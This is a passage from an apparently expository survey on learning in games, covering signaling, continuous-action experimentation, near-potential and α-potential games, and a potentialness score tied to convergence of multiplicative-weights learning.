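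A rising H also doesn't ensure a good language. With three states and three signals, the sender may use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals for the third. The receiver then guesses right half the time for the first two states and always for the third, so two thirds of messages succeed. To do better, the sender would have to use one of the third state's signals for one of the first two, and the receiver would have to reinterpret that signal at the same time. In an example by Hu and colleagues, the success rate is 80 percent of the maximum. They prove that every network of this type, linking states to signals, emerges with positive probability if no state with several signals is linked to a signal with several states. With two states and two signals, only a perfect language meets this condition, and Argiento and colleagues had already proved in 2009 that the players always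 find one.

### Actions that vary continuously

Someone who chooses a price or an amount of effort cannot keep a separate record for each possible action. *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) studies players who estimate the slope of their payoff by experiment. Each player changes their action by a small amount d, up or down at random, compares the payoffs, and moves in the better direction by an amount proportional to the difference.

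All players experiment at once, so a player cannot tell whether their own change or someone else's caused the difference. Let εᵢ be +1 if player i tries an increase and −1 if player i tries a decrease. Player i's estimate of the slope is approximately

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ εᵢεₖ ∂uᵢ/∂xₖ.

The signs are independent, so the sum has mean zero and learning follows the slopes on average. Bervoets and colleagues scale down the moves when an action is near zero so that it never becomes negative.

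An ordinal potential is enough here, unlike with mixed strategies. If the potential's slope in each player's action has the same sign as the slope of that player's payoff, every term in the potential's rate of change is non-negative. For such games, Bervoets and colleagues prove that all limit points are rest points of the averaged equation. If the equilibria are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability one.

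They also prove that this equilibrium is stable, unless the players form two groups and each player affects only players in the other group. Two players always form such groups. In the formula, the first term is zero at an equilibrium, and both players' errors contain the same factor ε₁ε₂. So if each player benefits from the other's action, the noise moves both actions up or both down. It may never move play away from an equilibrium that is unstable only when one action rises and the other falls.

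Tatarenko (2018), in *Stochastic Learning in Potential Games*, has agents draw their actions from normal distributions and adjust these distributions using only their own actions and payoffs. The analysis uses a convergence theorem for the Robbins–Monro procedure that requires the rest points to form finitely many connected pieces. Another theorem rules out convergence to points from which the averaged motion leads away in every direction. Noise therefore keeps agents from settling at local minima of the potential, but the two main results, as the introduction summarises them, still allow convergence to saddle points.

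### When the potential is slightly wrong

Suppose now that players know their payoffs, but the game is only close to a potential game with potential P. Specifically, suppose that whenever one player switches strategies, the player's gain differs from the change in P by at most δ. A switch that gains the player more than δ must then raise P, but one that gains less may lower it.

In *Learning in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo consider players who take turns in random order and switch only when they gain. They show that in a finite game with h outcomes, play ends up among outcomes where no player can gain more than δh by switching alone.

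The bound follows from adding up the changes in P around a loop. Play eventually enters a set of outcomes that it keeps revisiting. Suppose that at one of these outcomes, some player's best switch gains g. That player eventually makes the switch, and play can then return to the outcome by a chain of switches that visits no outcome twice. The loop has at most h switches, and the changes in P around it add up to zero. The first switch raises P by at least g − δ. Each of the others benefits the player who makes it, so it lowers P by less than δ, if at all. Hence g is at most hδ.

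The number of outcomes grows quickly with the number of players. A game with ten players and two strategies each has 1,024 outcomes, so if no player can gain more than 1 by switching, the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.001. With δ = 0, it gives the familiar result that play reaches a Nash equilibrium.

For the replicator dynamics, where all players learn at once, the variance identity acquires an error term. Write each player's payoffs as the corresponding values of the expected potential Φ plus an error. The errors of any two strategies differ by at most δ, so their standard deviation is at most δ/2. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of player i's payoffs across the strategies in use, then

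dΦ/dt ≥ Σᵢ σᵢ(σᵢ − δ/2).

A player whose payoffs vary enough raises the potential Φ, and any other player can lower it at a rate of at most δ²/16. Play must therefore keep returning to states where all the σᵢ are small, because otherwise Φ would eventually exceed its maximum. Those states include ones near rest points that are not equilibria, and the inequality does not imply that play ever settles.

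Candogan and colleagues also bound the effect on log-linear learning. With noise level τ (the 1/β of the earlier section), the long-run share of time in any outcome differs from its value in the potential game by at most δ(h − 1)/τ. In the two-player A/B game with τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.15, so players who would have spent 99.3 percent of the time at the best outcome still spend at least 84 percent there. As the noise vanishes, play concentrates on outcomes whose potential is within 4(h − 1)δ of the maximum. In the example this margin is 0.12, and only the best outcome is that close.

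If a game has no potential, learning can converge in it but fail to converge, even approximately, in a game with nearly the same payoffs. Candogan and colleagues give two games with three strategies per player that differ in one outcome, where both players earn a small θ > 0 in one game and −θ in the other. In the first game, players who take turns updating their strategies reach that outcome and stay there. In the second, they never settle and keep returning to outcomes where someone could gain almost 1 by switching.

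### Measuring how close a game is to a potential game

The closest potential game is fairly easy to compute, at least for small games, because a potential is defined by linear equations. In 2011, Ozan Candogan and others showed that the list of the mover's gains from every possible switch by one player splits in exactly one way into two perpendicular parts, a potential part and a harmonic part. Each gain in the potential part is the change in a single function of the outcome. In the harmonic part, the gains from all the switches available at any outcome add up to zero, as in matching pennies, where the loser's possible gain equals the winner's possible loss.

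Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, define a game's potentialness as the length of its potential part divided by the sum of the lengths of its potential and harmonic parts. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one.

For example, we can add a side bet to the two-player A/B game. Player 1 wins s from player 2 if their choices match and pays player 2 s if they differ. The gains in the A/B game have length √10 ≈ 3.16, and those from the bet have length 4s, so the potentialness is 3.16/(3.16 + 4s).

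| Stake s | Potentialness | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.61 | Both play A; both play B |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Between 0.44 and 0.61 | Both play A |
| Above 1 | Below 0.44 | None |

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of player and strategy counts, with all payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 bands of potentialness and ran exponential multiplicative weights on them, starting from equal probabilities and slowly shrinking the step size. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, every player's payoff was within a relative 10⁻⁸ of the best-reply payoff.

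Learning rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. One reason is that higher potentialness makes a strict pure equilibrium more likely, and only strict equilibria attract all nearby paths under this kind of learning. But even among games with a strict pure equilibrium, learning converged more often when potentialness was higher. Larger random games had lower potentialness on average.

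The score predicts average convergence across games better than convergence in a single game. When Bichler and colleagues started each game from 25 random points, the share of starts that converged varied widely between games with similar scores. Runs that had not converged within 2,000 rounds counted as failures, even if they were only slow. The score depends only on gains from switching, so it doesn't measure the players' total payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 1, for example, even though both players get less at its equilibrium than they would by cooperating.

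When valuations were known, the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, scored lowest, and learning did not converge. Learning converged in the first-price and second-price auctions, which scored higher. When bidders' valuations were private, the scores rose with the number of possible valuations, and the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium that learning could find. These games were small, with two bidders and four possible bids each, because the main matrix in the calculation grows exponentially with the number of players. With five actions each, the matrix has about 10,000 entries for two players and more than 10 million for four.

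### α-potential games

The same idea extends to games with infinitely many strategies. A game is an α-potential game if there is a function Φ such that, whenever one player alone changes strategy, the change in Φ is within α of that player's gain. So at a maximum of Φ, no player can gain more than α by changing strategy alone. The definition is informative only if α is small, since every game with bounded payoffs satisfies it for a large enough α.

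In a Markov α-potential game, the strategies are whole policies. Etesami credits the concept to Guo and colleagues, whose examples include team games with small individual differences. Suppose the two robots of the previous section also receive a private bonus of between 0 and 0.01 in every round. With γ = 0.9, changing a policy alters the total bonus by at most 0.1. The shared value is therefore a potential with α = 0.1, which is small compared with the values of 10 and 18 at the two equilibria.

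Etesami's players estimate the advantage of every action from samples of the actions they took. The estimator divides each sample by the probability of the action taken, to make up for rare actions appearing in few samples. Dividing by a tiny probability would produce very large errors, so the algorithm keeps every probability at or above a fixed floor. With a floor of 0.025, each sample is multiplied by at most 40.

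His main lemma shows that when all n players update simultaneously, the expected improvement in the potential is at least a multiple of the relative entropy between old and new policies, minus nα and terms for sampling noise, biased estimates, and the joint effects of simultaneous moves. The nα term arises because the proof switches players to their new policies one at a time, and each player's change in payoff can differ from the change in potential by up to α.

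Smaller steps shrink the joint effects faster than the improvement but leave nα unchanged, so this term matters more as learning slows down. Etesami avoids this amplification when the potential is a discounted sum of a function of states and actions, as in some exact Markov potential games. The error then enters the final bound on the average Nash gap as α rather than nα. In one application, job scheduling, job owners choose among machines whose condition changes with use. Each owner learns only from their own delays, and the part of the gap that never vanishes is small when the owners' choices only weakly affect how the machines change.

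Plank and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, find α from the structure of the game. In one of their examples, each player steers a position that also moves at random, and pays for the effort and for the distance from others. Player i's cost contains the term ωᵢⱼ(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)², where ωᵢⱼ is how much i cares about being close to j. Each player observes only their own position. Plank and Zhang prove that α is at most proportional to

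C = maxᵢ Σⱼ |ωᵢⱼ − ωⱼᵢ|,

the largest total asymmetry for any player. The factor depends on the means and variances of the positions that the players' policies can produce.

If the weights are symmetric, C is zero and the game has an exact potential. A player's policy consists of a slope, which determines how strongly they correct a deviation from their average position, and an intercept, which moves that average. The potential splits into a part for the slopes, which satisfies gradient dominance, and a part for the intercepts, which is strongly convex when written as a cost. When all players take gradient steps at once, the distance to the equilibrium therefore shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round. The computation needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to the number of players and to ln(1/ε).

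This equilibrium is the global maximizer of the potential but generally not of the aggregate payoff. The distance between two players appears twice in the total cost, once for each player, but only once in the potential. The players therefore put less effort into staying close than would be best for the group.

With asymmetric weights, each player's gradient differs from the gradient of Φ by an amount proportional to C. Plank and Zhang limit the size of the intercepts to keep these errors bounded. They prove that learning still converges at the same kind of rate, but to an approximate equilibrium whose error is proportional to C.
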